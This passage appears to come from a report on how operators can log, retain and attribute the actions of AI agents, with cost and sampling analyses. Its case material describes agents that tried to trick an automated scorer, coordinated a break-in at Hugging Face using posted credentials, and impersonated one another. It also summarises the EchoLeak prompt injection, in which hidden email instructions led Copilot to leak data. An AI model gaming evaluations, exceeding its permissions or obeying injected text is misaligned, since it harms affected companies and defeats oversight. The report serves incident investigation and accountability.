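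The evidence for some agents is good. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. In both cases, the investigators could compare the agent's transcript with its messages. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its writer and became more confident that a name usually belonged to one agent. But one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, and some agents afterwards began to sign their messages cryptographically.

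It was harder to establish whose instructions an agent had followed. OpenAI's prompts told the agents to use only the intended flaw in their assigned software, so the attack did not come from them. Agents gave each other assignments on the board. The search for credentials began with a request from one agent, and METR thinks that another, MARB051, passed it on to 38148c. The evidence for this link is that 38148c's reasoning mentions reporting to "MARB".

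Many agents seem to have joined without any instruction. The analysis agents examined 100 that joined during the busiest hour and labelled only 25 as joining even partly because of a direct assignment or a division of labour. Almost all of the 100 wanted information about ExploitGym's automated scorer, which they hoped to trick. The investigators didn't have time to check the analysis agents' labels carefully.

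A single chain from person to agent to tool can't represent this. Nian and colleagues propose that when a result comes from joint behaviour, an auditor should recover the relevant part of the network of interactions. For the break-in, this would mean finding out who read which message and what they did next. The investigators tried this for the most important messages but reconstructed only some of the links. They never located the transcript of the agent that introduced signatures, and after leaving OpenAI's offices they could no longer tell which agent had written one of the passages they quote.

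### What a 1% sample would have left

The gaps in these transcripts came from OpenAI's searches, from resets and from transcripts that ended early, not from trace sampling. We can still work out what would have remained if OpenAI had randomly kept 1% of its transcripts and deleted the rest.

It would have had about 12 transcripts from agents that used the board, including about seven from attackers.

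| Question | METR's transcripts | A random 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Did any agents attack Hugging Face? | Yes | 99.9% chance of keeping at least one attacker's transcript |
| How many took part? | About 700 | An estimate anywhere from about 200 to 1,300 |
| Who were the main coordinators? | The analysis agents identified eleven | 10% chance of keeping the transcript of at least one |
| Which run found the credentials? | The one called 38148c | 1% chance of keeping its transcript |

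The sample would have been enough to uncover the attack and explain roughly how it worked, since all seven surviving transcripts would probably have mentioned the board. OpenAI could then have copied the board, which trace sampling would not have affected. But OpenAI would have found tens of thousands of messages there signed with invented names, and could have connected only about 1% of them to a run.

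An investigator could have counted the names, used them to follow the conversations, and seen that "38148c" claimed to have found credentials. Without the transcript, it would have been much harder to tell whether that agent had found them, had copied the claim from another agent, or was using someone else's name.

### The same attack in Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company ran AI analysis agents over its own log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. In hours rather than days, the agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Researchers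 at OpenAI had a similar problem until OpenAI turned the filters off. A company that plans to use AI in an investigation should probably test in advance whether filters will block its requests.

The server logs contained a lot about what the attackers had done but much less about who they were. In its disclosure, Hugging Face correctly described a swarm of autonomous agents but did not know which model they ran on. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

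*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Because both companies had a record of the same credentials, they could connect the attacker on Hugging Face's side with the operator on OpenAI's.

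The same credentials would have been much less useful for identifying an individual agent, because hundreds of agents could use 38148c's discovery once it posted it on the board. Many also worked through the same third-party sandbox, an isolated environment on rented machines, so a network address might not have distinguished them either.

Hugging Face's and METR's accounts agree on the outline of the attack. The replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* covers 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. It begins at 02:28 on 9 July, with the attackers still confined to a third-party sandbox, and the number of actions spikes on 11 July. METR also dates the agents' access to such a sandbox to 9 July and the main attack to 11 July. But METR counts agents and messages, while Hugging Face counts actions, so readers cannot tell from the published totals how many actions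 appear in both records.

Outside researchers later found a third record, a set of links the agents had created with a public link-shortening service to pass pieces of code around. The links were still online more than two months later. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the researchers reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code from them. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it told the researchers that the code duplicated what it already had.

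This is encouraging evidence about Hugging Face's log, because someone who found the material independently uncovered nothing new to the company. But it applies only to activity that went through the link shortener, and it depends on Hugging Face's word that the two sets match.

### Estimating what two logs both missed

Comparing two logs can show the gaps in each and help estimate how many events are missing from both. When we compared the gateway's log with the database's list of changes earlier, we assumed that the database recorded every deletion. Suppose now that neither record is complete. On one day, the example company's agent-side records contain 900 successful deletions, the database's log contains 800, and 760 appear in both.

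| | In the database's log | Not in the database's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent-side records | 760 | 140 |
| Not in the agent-side records | 40 | About 7 (estimated) |

The 800 deletions in the database's log serve as a test of the agent-side records, which contain 760 of them, or 95%. If the agent-side records also contain 95% of all deletions, the total is 900 / 0.95, or about 947. The general formula is

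N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events in the two logs and m is the number in both. Together, the logs contain 940 different deletions, so about seven are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The message test at OpenAI was the first step of this calculation. The investigators sampled one record, the board, and measured how much of that sample the other record contained.

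The estimate has a standard deviation of about three deletions, which gives a range of roughly 941 to 953, so chance has little effect on it. The assumption that the two logs lose events independently is a much greater source of error. It means that a deletion missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second.

Suppose both logs pass through the same collector, and it crashes for an hour in which agents make another 100 deletions. The true total is now about 1,047, but the three counts are still 900, 800 and 760. No calculation based on these counts can reveal the missing hour, so the estimate is still 947, with the same narrow range.

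A partial blind spot has a smaller effect in the same direction. In the next example, both logs work well for most of the day but lose half their entries during an overload.

| Period | True number of deletions | Agent-side records | Database's log | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,000 | 950 | 800 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Overload | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
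| Whole day | 1,200 | 1,050 | 900 | 810 | 1,167 |

Over the whole day, 60 deletions are missing from both logs, but the estimate is only 27. The company gets the right total if it estimates the two periods separately and adds the results. To do that, it has to know when the overload happened, and each log must have recorded some of the events during it.

The board and the transcripts in OpenAI's investigation also shared a blind spot. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would appear in neither, because OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board. Tracing more messages would never reveal such an agent. Hugging Face's log would be a better place to look, because the agent's actions should appear there however it communicated.

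The opposite error occurs when records of the same event fail to match. If the two logs use different formats for customer numbers and the company misses 40 of the 760 true matches, the estimated total rises from 947 to 1,000. METR had a similar problem when it linked the writers and readers of important messages. Its list grew to about 110,000 messages, far more than the board contained. Some were duplicates, because the analysis had failed to connect a message's writer with its reader, but the investigators expect that a larger share were messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An agent's record of its attempts is usually longer than a service's record of what succeeded, so the company must exclude failed deletions before comparing the logs.

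The most reliable way to match events is with an identifier that the agent's software sends with each request and both sides record. A customer number works almost as well for deletions, since a customer's records are rarely deleted twice. Matching by time alone is much less reliable. If the company has 10,000 deletions a day, one happens about every nine seconds. With an error of 12 seconds in either direction, as in the median case at OpenAI, about three deletions would fit each entry.

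With a third log, the company can test whether the first two tend to miss the same events. It can take all the deletions in the third log and check whether those missing from the first are more likely than the rest to be missing from the second. The third log has to be separate enough to contain some of the events that the others lost, so a copy of either one would not work.

For attribution, the estimate is most useful as a measure of how complete the records are. In the earlier example of 100 suspects, instance 37 had a 1% probability of having made the wrongful deletion. If its agent-side records appear intact and show no deletion, and such records capture a random 95% of deletions, the probability falls to about 0.05%. That figure is too low if harmful deletions are more likely than others to go unrecorded.

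The method cannot identify any of the missing events. The company would know that about seven deletions are in neither log, but not which customers they affected.

### Finding an author from the text alone

Sometimes the only evidence left is something an agent wrote, such as an email or a report. Nian and colleagues use the term "recover" for a class of methods that work with whatever evidence survives, including in these cases. One such method, implicit execution tracing, marks the text each agent generates so that someone can later identify which agent wrote it from the text alone. In controlled experiments, information about responsibility could be partly recovered when the ordinary logs were missing.

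A common way to mark text is to slightly bias the model's choice of words. A language model has several plausible next tokens at each step. A secret key divides all possible tokens into two halves, differently at each step, and the software makes the model a little more likely to choose from the preferred half. Readers don't notice the bias, but someone with the key can detect it by counting how often the text uses preferred tokens. If each agent instance has its own key, the key that best fits the text points to the instance that wrote it.

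More suspects means more text is needed to identify the right one. Suppose an agent chooses a preferred token 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a text of 200 tokens, the right key would match about 120 of them. With 1,200 agents, as on the message board, about three wrong keys would match at least as many by chance. In a text of 500 tokens, the right key would match about 300, and any wrong key would be very unlikely to match as many.

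A typical message on the board was much shorter than that. An investigator could combine all the messages under one name, but only if a single agent had written them. The company would also have to mark the text from the start, because nobody can add marks to an email that an agent has already sent.

Tool calls are harder to watermark than ordinary prose because the model has less freedom in its choice of tokens. When the sub-agent calls `delete_records` for customer 4127, it has almost none. If the watermark changed the number, the tool would delete a different customer's records. The call that an investigator most wants to attribute may therefore contain almost no watermark, even if its text survives.

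A mark also identifies the writer, who may not be the one who acted. On the board, agents shared programs that others copied and ran. If one agent writes a deletion script and another runs it, the mark in the script identifies the agent that wrote it. An investigator needs a record of the execution to find out who ran it.

Many actions produce no generated text. In the second test at OpenAI, one message came from a background program that an agent had started, and it appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The program wrote the message automatically, so it would not have contained a mark on the model's choice of words. Deleting the customer's records leaves only a gap in the database, which cannot carry an author's mark.

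## What complete recording costs and which mixtures support attribution

An operator could avoid most of this reconstruction by recording every action from the start. The usual objection is the price, which depends heavily on how much each record contains. At the example company, storing the full content of all runs takes 500 GB a day, or 182.5 TB a year. Storing one 1 KB entry for each consequential action takes 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop.

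### Ingestion, indexing, storage and retrieval

A cloud provider may charge for receiving data (ingestion), making it searchable (indexing), keeping it (storage) and reading it back (retrieval). The figures below use list prices from late 2026, mostly for US regions, and exclude free allowances and discounts. Some price lists use gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes, but the two are treated as equal here.

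Google Cloud combines the first two charges. Its log service costs $0.50 per gigabyte, including indexing and 30 days of storage, then $0.01 per gigabyte for each further month. Searches are free. Plain file storage is much cheaper. Google Cloud's archive class costs about $0.0012 per gigabyte a month, plus $0.05 per gigabyte to read anything back (*Cloud Storage pricing*). The table applies these rates to the company once it has a full year of data.

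| Charge | All content | Action entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion and indexing, with 30 days' storage | $7,500 a month | $30 a month |
| Keeping the rest of the year in the log service | $1,675 a month | $7 a month |
| Keeping the whole year in archive storage instead | $219 a month | $1 a month |
| Reading one day's data back from the archive | $25 each time | $0.10 each time |

Most of the $9,175 a month for searchable content goes to ingesting the data. Keeping it for another month costs a fiftieth as much, so an operator that deletes logs after 30 days to save money is cutting the cheapest part of the bill.

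Other providers charge separately for ingestion and indexing. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch* describes an application that produces 72 TB of spans a month and indexes 2% of them. The bill is $14,671, of which only $540 is for indexing. At the same rates, the example company would pay about $4,540 a month for ingestion and $1,340 to index every span. Datadog, a monitoring company, lists ingestion at $0.10 per gigabyte and indexing at $1.27 per million spans for seven days. The example company would pay about $1,500 for ingestion and $2,290 for indexing, plus a charge for each machine.

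What a service charges for affects the bill as much as its rate does. Google's separate tracing service charges $0.20 per million spans, whatever their size, so the company's 1.8 billion spans a month would cost $360. Langfuse charges $8 per 100,000 units, and counts each trace and each operation within it as a unit. At that rate, before volume discounts, the company would pay about $146,000 a month, nearly 20 times the price of putting the same content into Google's log service. Langfuse's price includes tools for examining agent runs, but an operator that needs only evidence doesn't have to buy them for every run.

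Some hosted tools also can't keep traces long enough. LangChain keeps LangSmith's basic traces for 14 days and its extended ones for up to 180, which has been the maximum for hosted customers' new traces since September 2026. Datadog keeps traces of language-model applications for 15 days and sells extensions to 30, 60 or 90. With either product's shortest retention period, the trace of the wrongful deletion would have expired a month before the customer complained. A company that wanted to keep traces for a full year would have to export them to its own storage. AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Costs* similarly recommends file storage for logs that a company must keep for years. It also lists a charge of $0.005 per gigabyte searched in AWS's log service, so searching 45 days of the company's content would cost about $113.

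Archives are cheap only if the files are large. If the company wrote each run to Google's archive as a separate file, the charge for 30 million write operations a month would be $1,500, about seven times the charge for storage. Putting 1,000 runs in each file would reduce the write charge to $1.50. The problem is worse for action entries because several of the cheaper storage classes bill every file as at least 128 KB, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. A year of separate 1 KB entries would be billed as 93 TB instead of 730 GB.

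An archive also needs a separate index. If the investigator knows only that the deletion happened in the past 45 days, reading everything back costs $1,125 and leaves 22.5 TB to search. An action entry with the customer's number, the time and the trace identifier points to one file, which costs a few cents to read.

### Recording compared with running the models

A million tokens of text take up about 4 MB, so recording them in Google's log service costs about $0.002. Prices for processing them with a model vary widely. Wells, in *The Hidden Cost of Sampling in Agent Observability*, gives $5.00 per million tokens for leading models, which is 2,500 times the cost of recording them. At that price, the example company's 125 billion tokens a day would cost $18.75 million a month to process and $7,500 to record.

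Wells works in marketing for Galileo, which sells a cheaper alternative, so the $5.00 figure may be a little high. Real bills also depend on discounts for repeated context and on the mix of input and output. But the conclusion holds even at $0.02 per million tokens, which Wells gives as the price of Galileo's small evaluation models. The model bill would then be $75,000 a month, ten times the cost of recording.

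The comparison also holds for larger runs if the extra data is text that the model processed, but not if the software saves a lot of other data. If the example company's runs averaged 56 MB, like the tasks in the quoting system that Yu and colleagues examined, ingestion would cost $840,000 a month, and the company would have good reason to review what data it was storing.

### Repeated context and payloads stored by hash

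Much of that data is likely to be conversation history that the software saves again with every model call. Suppose the instructions and tool definitions take up s kilobytes, each step adds d kilobytes to the history, and the run has n model calls. The logged inputs then total

n × s + d × n(n − 1) / 2

whereas the distinct text is only s + d(n − 1). The second term in the first formula grows with the square of the number of calls, so for a long run, doubling its length roughly quadruples its log. The table assumes 8 KB of instructions and 1 KB per step.

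| Model calls | Size if every input is logged in full | Distinct text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 KB | 17 KB | 7 |
| 25 | 500 KB | 32 KB | 16 |
| 50 | 1.6 MB | 57 KB | 29 |
| 200 | 21.5 MB | 207 KB | 104 |

A run with 25 calls reaches the 500 KB assumed for the example company, though only 32 KB of it is distinct.

To avoid storing the same content repeatedly, software can save each payload under its hash. It divides a model's input into blocks, such as the instructions, each message and each tool result, computes a 32-byte hash of each block, and saves only blocks whose hashes aren't already in the store. The record of the model call then contains only a list of hashes, which anyone who needs the full input can use to look up the blocks and reassemble them in order.

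In the 25-call run, the lists contain 325 hashes, or about 10 KB. The run therefore takes 42 KB instead of 500 KB, and the company's one-year searchable record would cost about $770 a month instead of $9,175. This twelvefold reduction depends on the invented sizes in the table, but it is within the range that Yu and colleagues measured with a similar method.

The same hashes can serve as evidence. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their company's governance software, which is built on OpenTelemetry and adds content hashes to the records it prepares for auditors. If the gateway's signed entry for the deletion includes the hash of the tool's input, an investigator can check that the stored input is the original. Deleting the input later would not break the chain of entries.

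If the store loses a shared block, every record that refers to it becomes incomplete. Before deleting a block, the company has to check that no other record still needs it. Hashes of personal data also need a secret value, as described earlier for customer numbers, but a different secret for every block would give identical blocks different hashes, so they could not be shared. One secret for each run is a reasonable compromise, because records within a run can still share blocks. Only blocks that recur between runs, such as the instructions, have to be stored again for each run.

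### Four policies compared

In the comparison below, the tail sampler keeps the 10,000 runs a day that delete a record, the 8,000 that contain an error and a random 1% of all runs. As before, its deletion policy catches 99% of deletions. The gateway fails to record one action in a thousand. Prices are for Google's log service unless the table lists another service.

| Policy | Monthly cost | Chance of identifying the instance after 20 days | After 45 days | Can the investigator explain the cause on day 45? | Can the investigator rule out other instances on day 45? |
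|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% head sampling, kept for 30 days | $75 | 1% | 0% | No | No |
| Tail sampling, kept for 30 days | $210 | 99% | 0% | No | No |
| Every action entry and 1% of traces, kept for a year | $130 | 99.9% | 99.9% | In about 1% of cases | Yes, unless they could bypass the gateway |
| Every action entry and all payloads, kept for a year | $9,200, or $260 with the payloads in archive storage | 99.9% | 99.9% | Usually | Yes, unless they could bypass the gateway |

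The 45-day complaint is one case. If discovery delays average 60 days, the survival formula gives a 0.4% chance of identifying the instance under the first policy, 39% under the second, and 99.7% under the third and fourth.

The second policy fails on day 45 only because its records have expired. Keeping them for 90 days would cost another $8 a month and raise the chance of identifying the instance from zero to 99%. The investigator would also have the full trace to explain the cause. This is very good value for actions that a company can name in advance, but the policy would still miss many deletions by unlisted tools or in long runs.

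The third policy costs less than tail sampling and identifies the instance almost every time, but it rarely explains why the agent chose that customer. Replacing its random 1% of traces with the tail sampler's selection would raise the cost to about $295 a month and explain most deletions.

However, the fourth policy with archived payloads costs $260, which is less than that combination, and it keeps the content of every run. Sampling the payloads saves a lot of money when they are stored in a searchable log but almost none when they are archived. MLflow suggests a similar arrangement, in which the operator samples the searchable traces and sends the complete stream to cheap storage for possible forensic or compliance work. The investigator has to wait for archived files to be found and unpacked, but that delay matters little 45 days after the event.

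These prices cover only the data. A tail sampler needs machines that can handle all 500 GB a day, and the gateway needs at least two machines, a second log and people to maintain them. One engineer's salary would exceed every figure in the table. Most of the cost of complete action entries comes from building a gateway that agents can't bypass, which costs about the same whether it records two million actions a day or two thousand.

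### Keeping everything for an initial period

Ezell and colleagues recommend deciding which logs to keep by time and risk instead of by random selection. Developers and deployers would store complete activity logs for an initial period by default and keep them longer if an incident needed further investigation. They could also keep logs longer in settings where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples are agents that help with financial decisions, can make purchases through a person's accounts, or view certain information, such as content about weapons.

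A complete activity log, in their definition, contains all the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent:

| Component | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI model | Prompts and outside information, such as the text of web pages | Reasoning traces, planned actions, final actions and answers |
| The software around the models | The original user prompt, the system prompt, tool results and logs from executed code | Calls to other services, code to execute, results shown to the user, and the decisions of classifiers and guardrails |

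Each record also needs the time, anonymised identifiers for the user and session, location data, and an identifier for the model or component. If one model checks another's answers, the log covers both.

Ezell and colleagues want operators to keep information that an activity log may lack. This includes the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it (such as the contents of a shopping cart), how the agent gained access to the tool, and the exact version of the system. In the wrongful deletion case, the 1 KB action entry would not show whether the account looked like a duplicate, but a copy of the customer's record from before the agent ran would.

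Most of the products described earlier record far less than this by default. Ezell and colleagues base their recommendation on what investigators would need, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation. They didn't test how often the extra information changes the outcome of an investigation.

They don't set a length for the initial period, but they recommend practices similar to Anthropic's 2025 retention terms, which were 30 days by default and up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. Thirty days would not be enough for the wrongful deletion. Extending the period when an investigation begins only helps if the logs haven't expired by then, and the company has no reason to investigate before the customer complains. To keep the logs long enough, the company would have to classify account deletion as a risky setting beforehand.

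### A read that turns out to be the disclosure

That classification is hardest for actions that look harmless. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information did not show whether Copilot had failed to detect that the instructions were malicious or had detected it and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning.

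Suppose something similar happens at the example company, which keeps complete content for 30 days and action entries for a year. An agent reads an email with hidden instructions, opens a customer's file, and then requests a web page whose address contains the customer's bank details, which gives them to the website's owner. The gateway records only deletions, payments and sent messages, so it records none of these three steps, which are all reads. The customer discovers the leak after 60 days.

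| Entries kept for a year | Monthly cost | What the investigator finds on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions, payments and sent messages | $37 | Nothing about the leak |
| These plus every request to an outside address | $37 to $400, depending on the number of requests | The web request, the bank details in its address and the instance that sent it |
| Every tool call, with a hash of its result | $400 | The agent's reads of the email and the customer's file as well, but not their text |
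| Every tool call, plus all payloads in archive storage | $620 | The hidden instructions as well |

With the first set of entries, the tiered design fails completely. The web request was a consequential action because it disclosed something outside the agent, but the gateway's rule classified requests by the type of tool instead of the effect. Treating every outside request as a possible disclosure solves the problem for this leak.

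A record that leaves out reads doesn't help when the read itself is the disclosure. An agent might open a salary file and show its contents to an employee who isn't allowed to see them, without sending anything outside the company. To cover such cases, the gateway has to record reads too. At 22 million tool calls a day, a year of entries would cost about $400 a month. That is roughly 11 times the price of the narrower set of entries, but still small, and nobody has to decide in advance which calls matter.

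The hashes of the results are useful even after the company has deleted the text. If a document leaks, an investigator with access to the secret values can hash it and search for matching entries to list the agent instances that had read exactly that document. The method fails if even one character of the file has changed or if the agent read only part of it.

Gateway logs, like transcripts, don't capture what a script does once it is running. If a shell command starts a script that reads a thousand files, the gateway records one call, and only the file system's own log could show which files the script opened.

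### Privacy and the danger of the store

A log of every read also records what employees and customers asked about. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy requirements and confidentiality agreements can prevent an organisation from keeping logs or sharing them with outside investigators. They add that organisations are unsure how documenting an incident affects their legal liability, which gives them a reason to document less.

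Some customers have zero-retention contracts with the model's provider. Anthropic offers them for Claude Code to qualified customers on its enterprise plan, and makes exceptions only to comply with the law or combat misuse. If Anthropic flags a session for violating its usage policy, it may keep the content for up to two years. This exception would probably not help with the wrongful deletion, because no one would have a reason to flag a routine account clean-up.

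A zero-data-retention contract limits only the provider's records. The company operating the agent could still run the gateway itself and store the entries on its own machines. This may suit both sides, since the company that has to answer to its own customers would hold the evidence. But outside investigators would depend on that company for the records, and it may be the party under investigation.

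The terms for zero retention also differ by model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require data retention by default, and separate policies determine whether organisations with zero retention can use them. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict eligibility criteria for zero-retention contracts and think these criteria could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

A large store of sensitive content is dangerous even if the company is entitled to keep it. The example company's archive would contain a year of customer data, internal documents and any passwords that appeared in tool results. Someone who broke into it would get everything, whereas a 1% sample kept for 30 days would expose less than a thousandth as much. This risk is a much better reason to sample than the archive's cost of $219 a month.

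Shorter retention reduces the danger but also loses evidence. The table again uses an assumed average of 60 days for harms to be discovered.

| How long the company keeps payloads | Content exposed if someone breaks in | Harms discovered before the payloads expire |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 TB | 39% |
| 90 days | 45 TB | 78% |
| 180 days | 90 TB | 95% |
| 365 days | 182.5 TB | 99.8% |

Extending retention from 30 to 90 days triples the exposed content and doubles the share of harms the company can explain. Extending it from 180 to 365 days doubles the exposed content and raises that share by about five percentage points. Keeping payloads for 90 to 180 days and action entries for a year therefore seems reasonable. Cost barely affects the choice, because Google's archive class charges for at least 365 days even if the company deletes the files earlier.

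Another option is to mask sensitive data before storing it. AWS charges $0.12 per gigabyte to find and mask such data in logs, and Datadog charges $0.30 per gigabyte to scan for it. For all the company's content, that is $1,800 or $4,500 a month, many times the price of the archive. Masking may also remove the evidence. If the software replaces every customer number with asterisks, no one can tell from the record whose account the agent deleted.

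Encryption avoids this problem. The company could encrypt each run's payloads with a separate key, keep the keys in another system and require two people to approve their use. To delete a run's payloads, including any backup copies, it would only have to destroy the key. An intruder who copied the archive but not the keys could not read the payloads. The system that holds the keys would then be the weak point, and the agents must have no access to it.

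The action entries are much less sensitive because they contain no prompts or documents. But they contain customer numbers, and the entry for the web request would contain the leaked bank details, so the company has to protect these entries too. If a company chose not to keep payloads because of privacy concerns, it could still keep the action entries and use them to identify the instance and clear the others.

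### Records too large for anyone to read

Another objection is that a complete record is useless because nobody could read it. Wells points out that people can't review the traces of all runs by hand. A single 500 KB run at the example company has about 94,000 words, as many as a novel, and the company has a million such runs a day.

An investigator who starts from a particular harm doesn't need to read every run. The action entry leads to one run, which is about 6,000 words long without the repeated context and takes less than half an hour to read. A model could read the runs of 100 suspects for about $63 at Wells's higher price. The much longer transcripts in METR's investigation cost about $300 each to analyse.

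The objection is stronger when nobody has noticed a harm yet. To find the wrongful deletion before the customer complained, software would have to review every run, which would cost $18.75 million a month with a leading model or $75,000 with Galileo's small ones. Wells recommends the small models for most of this work. Reviewing every run may well be worth the money, but that decision is separate from whether to record every run. A company that keeps a complete record and reviews only 1% of it will still have the other 99% if a complaint arrives.

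### Whether low-risk runs can be sampled

Wells argues that sampling suited ordinary software because its requests followed nearly identical paths, so any trace could represent many others. An agent can take a different path each time, even for the same question. In Wells's example, an agent guesses the wrong name for a database field, gets back no rows and no error, and treats the empty result as fact. Such failures occur mostly in unusual runs, which a sampler rarely keeps.

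MLflow makes a similar case against sampling agent runs. Like MLflow, Galileo has a product to promote, since it sells the models that would evaluate every trace. Wells also cites a Galileo survey in which 70.3% of teams that tested at least 90% of their AI's behaviours reported excellent reliability, compared with 32.4% of teams that tested less. The survey asked about testing, not about how many traces a team keeps, and careful teams may do more testing and better engineering.

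Attribution needs complete records because a 1% sample would miss about 99% of wrongful deletions, even if all the example company's runs followed exactly the same path. The argument about variety is sound for debugging, but it doesn't account for this need.

Wells accepts sampling for measurements such as latency and throughput, and suggests evaluating every run while keeping only a sample of the traces to save storage. An investigator would need every trace kept, even if only a sample of runs were evaluated, because an evaluation that found no problem is of little use after 45 days if the trace it examined is gone.

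Sampling low-risk runs is more defensible, provided that the company judges risk by what an instance can do rather than by how harmless its task sounds. The account clean-up in the example sounded harmless too. A run that summarises public web pages, has no access to customer data and can't send anything except its answer could do little harm that anyone would later need to attribute. The company could keep 1% of the payloads from such runs and have less text to protect. If the gateway records every tool call, the company can also check whether a run classified as low-risk did only what it was supposed to do.
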